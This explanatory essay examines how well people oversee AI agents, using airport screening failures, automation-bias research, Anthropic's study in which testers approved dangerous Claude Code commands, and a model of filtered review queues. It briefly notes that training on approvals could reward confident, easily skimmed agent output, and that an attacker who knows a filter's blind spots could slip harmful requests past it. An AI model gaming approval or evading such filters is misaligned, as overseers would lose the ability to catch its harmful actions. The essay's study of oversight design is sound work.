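After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and federal employees took over screening at most airports. Screeners now had a national employer and common standards for hiring and training. In 2015 undercover investigators tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through checkpoints, and screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials interviewed for *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). One investigator set off an alarm, and the screener who then patted him down missed a fake bomb taped to his back.

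These figures don't prove that screening got worse, because the older tests used standard objects such as guns, which were easier to find than hidden explosives. The screeners were not responsible for every failure in 2015. Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, also blamed technology and procedures in *TSA* (2015), his testimony to a House committee. But he said the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, so the result can't be attributed to unusually skilled testers.

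The results were consistent at all eight airports, including some that used private screeners, which is good evidence that it mattered little who employed the screeners. The results don't show whether working conditions matter, because private screeners must meet the same hiring and training standards as federal ones and receive at least equal pay, as GAO's *Screening Partnership Program* (2012) explains.

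An older comparison gives more reason to think that better working conditions help. In a joint test before 2001, one foreign country's screeners found more than twice as many objects as American screeners did. GAO visited five countries, most of which trained screeners for longer, certified them individually and paid them more. All five had much lower turnover. But these countries also differed in other ways, such as admitting only ticketed passengers to the checkpoint, and GAO couldn't tell which differences improved detection.

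More spending did not reliably improve detection at American airports. After 2009, the TSA spent $540 million on equipment for checked baggage and $11 million on training, but Roth's *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* (2015) reports that detection had not improved by 2014. In undercover checkpoint tests in 2017, the failure rate was still "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to a source quoted in Kerley and Cook's *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (2017).

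Screeners miss threats partly because real threats are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A screener with a federal job, good pay and a certificate can still spend years checking bags that contain no bombs.

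### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can read them, so the overseer starts to skim. Because the agent is usually right, she gets used to accepting what it proposes. She also stops doing the underlying task herself and gradually loses the knowledge needed to recognize a mistake.

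Their argument combines several effects that researchers have studied separately, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people an AI assistant that sometimes recommended the wrong ingredient for a meal. People still relied on the assistant too much when it explained its recommendations. They relied less on its wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it, wait for it or ask for it, but they least liked the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

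People who leave decisions to a machine may also struggle to take over from it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated driving task in which people chose routes with help from an expert system. After the system failed, people who had left the whole decision to it understood the situation less well and recovered more slowly than those who had kept a part in the decisions.

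Skill loss takes longer to develop, and the best-known evidence comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall.

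Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, who recorded brain activity while 54 people wrote essays. Connections between brain regions were weaker in people who used a chatbot. This is weak evidence about overseers, who judge an agent's work instead of asking it to write for them. Research on experienced developers who supervised coding agents is more relevant. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

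Poor oversight could also make the next model harder to oversee. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of their work. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorize actions while it is still working. They think better explanations won't be enough, because a tired person may not read them. They also doubt that better-aligned models will remove the need for oversight, because that would depend on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and because a system flexible enough to serve people with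 different needs will sometimes fail.

The case for fatigue and automation bias is strong. It is less certain that overseeing agents does lasting damage to a person's skill, because the main evidence concerns people who use AI to help with their own work. The retailer's overseer may never have processed refunds by hand, in which case she never learned the skill. Regular practice without the agents would help with that too.

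### What people approve and when they interrupt

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show approval fatigue on a large scale. Users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the testers didn't know that or what the study was measuring.

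Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may occur because people who click quickly get through more requests. But even early in a session, testers missed more than four-fifths of the commands, so long sessions explain only a small part of the problem.

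A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. If a tester and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have caught 89.6%. Adding a person who approves commands with little scrutiny therefore provides almost no extra protection, at least for commands like these.

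Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to let the classifier replace most approvals. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones, which would create work for someone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

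People seem to pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to hundreds of small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. They may reject many plans as a matter of taste, so this doesn't mean they catch 39% of the errors.

Users also change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work it does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

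Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which is plausible and counts against the idea that experience simply makes people passive. But users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Those users were trying to get their own work done. An overseer with forty agents and no project of her own would have fewer reasons to notice that one had gone off course.

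### Twelve graders and a bored overseer

How many errors overseers catch also depends on whether they can bear the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

Most of them began by marking every test again and comparing their marks with the AI's, but soon found this inefficient and frustrating. Some said they felt bored, tired or useless. One admitted to feeling bad about looking for answers that the AI had marked too generously, because finding one meant taking points from a student. Another, who concentrated on students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, had a better time.

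The graders then designed the tools they wanted. They wanted to sort answers by the AI's confidence, so that they could start with the lowest, and to know what kinds of mistakes it tended to make. Two groups deliberately left out a button for accepting or rejecting each answer, because it would tempt them to mark everything again. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other graders.

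Faas and colleagues used these workshops and earlier research on job design to derive twelve points for designers to consider, including variety, freedom to choose a method, and contact with colleagues. They did not measure whether following this advice would help people catch more errors, and twelve students and researchers can't represent every overseer. But the workshops show why an overseer might resent a job that consists of redoing a machine's work. The retailer could make its overseer's job more useful by asking her to find customers the agents wrongly refused, as well as refunds they should not have paid.

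### When a human check excuses a bad system

Ben Green raises a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that people can't do the oversight that most of these policies require. The policies can also do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable. An agency can buy software it should have rejected, promise that an official will check each decision, and blame the official when the software fails.

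A qualified overseer might make the promise of oversight more convincing. If the retailer's agents often misread its returns policy, hiring a certified overseer could reassure managers enough to keep the agents running, even if she missed half the mistakes. The European duty to assign competent overseers carries the same risk of false reassurance.

Green leaves room for people to check algorithms, but he wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before the public or its representatives approve it. For a company, that would mean testing the overseer together with the agents before relying on either. If the overseer caught too few errors, the company would have to fix the agents or limit what they could do, and more training for the overseer might not be enough.

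### Three hundred requests a day

Suppose one overseer is responsible for twenty agents, which together send her 300 requests in an eight-hour day. Three of the requests are harmful. If she reviews them all, she has 96 seconds for each. If she reviews only 30, she has 16 minutes for each and should notice more. The average number of harmful requests she misses per day is

missed = 3 × (1 − *s* × *d*)

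where *s* is the share of harmful requests that reach her and *d* is the share of those that she recognizes. The figures in the table are invented, except for the detection rate in the fourth row, which comes from Anthropic's testers.

| What she reviews | Share of harmful requests that reach her | Share of those she recognizes | Missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 100% | 50% | 1.5 |
| A random 30 | 10% | 90% | 2.73 |
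| 30 that a filter selects | 80% | 90% | 0.84 |
| All 300, clicking through like the testers | 100% | 13.6% | 2.59 |
| 30 from a weaker filter | 50% | 90% | 1.65 |
| 30 from the better filter, when she is tired | 80% | 50% | 1.8 |

The random sample works poorly because it contains a harmful request only about once every three days, and reading it more carefully doesn't change that. It would work much better for finding a common mistake, such as a misread policy.

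The filter helps her most under the first set of assumptions, but its advantage depends on both the share of harmful requests it sends her and the share of those she recognizes. If it sends her 80% of the harmful requests, she must recognize more than 62.5% of them to beat the 50% she would catch by reviewing everything. If she recognizes 90%, the filter must send her at least 56%. An attacker who learned what the filter detects could push it below that level without her noticing anything unusual in her queue.

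The filter may also make her more alert, because it raises the share of harmful requests in her queue from 1% to 8%. Wolfe's experiment suggests that people find targets more easily when targets are more common.

None of these totals reflects how much damage a request could do, so the retailer might send her every irreversible request and leave minor, reversible ones to the filter.

### Practices with evidence behind them

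There is good evidence for limiting workload. The hospitals in Aiken's study and Anthropic's testers both did worse as workload increased, although neither study assigned workload at random. Google's limit on events per on-call shift has the same rationale. But the testers did poorly even early in their sessions, which shows that limiting the number of requests won't achieve much if nearly all of them are trivial. The employer also has to remove the requests that don't need a person.

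Drills have even better evidence, at least in medicine. In 2011 David Cook and colleagues combined 609 studies of simulation training for health workers. The training produced large improvements in skill and moderate benefits for patients compared with no training. Practice can also reduce the tendency to miss threats because they are rare. In later experiments, Wolfe's group reduced the number of missed targets by giving people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. An overseer could start her shift with ten recorded requests, half of them harmful, and see her score before starting on real ones.

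Rotation is a sensible precaution, but it has less evidence behind it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, and between working with and without AI, as well as making them take breaks. In a 2015 experiment, William Helton and Paul Russell found that people watching for rare signals recovered better after a rest than after switching to another task. Moving a tired overseer to another queue may therefore help less than giving her a break. Periods of working without AI are meant to preserve her skill.

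Employers can test people by planting errors instead of waiting for a disaster. Before 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a system that projected images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray monitors and recorded whether they noticed. The retailer could do the same with fake refund requests that no agent can carry out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error should lead to a break, a change of task or more training, but warn that managers could misuse such monitoring to judge employees' performance. An overseer who feared for her job might learn to recognize the planted requests and pay less attention to the rest.

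Changes in detection rates are meaningful only if the tests stay comparable. In 1999 the aviation agency ran more tests with easy objects and fewer with hidden bombs. Its combined results appeared to show progress, but according to GAO there had been none. The retailer should therefore report each kind of planted request separately. It should also plant some before the filter, because the overseer would discover the filter's mistakes very slowly from real cases alone. In the example, if she checked ten requests a day from those the filter had let through, she would come across a harmful one about every 45 days.

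If the retailer planted two requests a day, it would have 100 results after 50 working days. If the overseer caught 60, her true detection rate for such requests would probably lie between 50% and 70%. By planting the same requests in the queues of certified and uncertified overseers, the retailer could also begin to find out whether the certificate was worth paying for.
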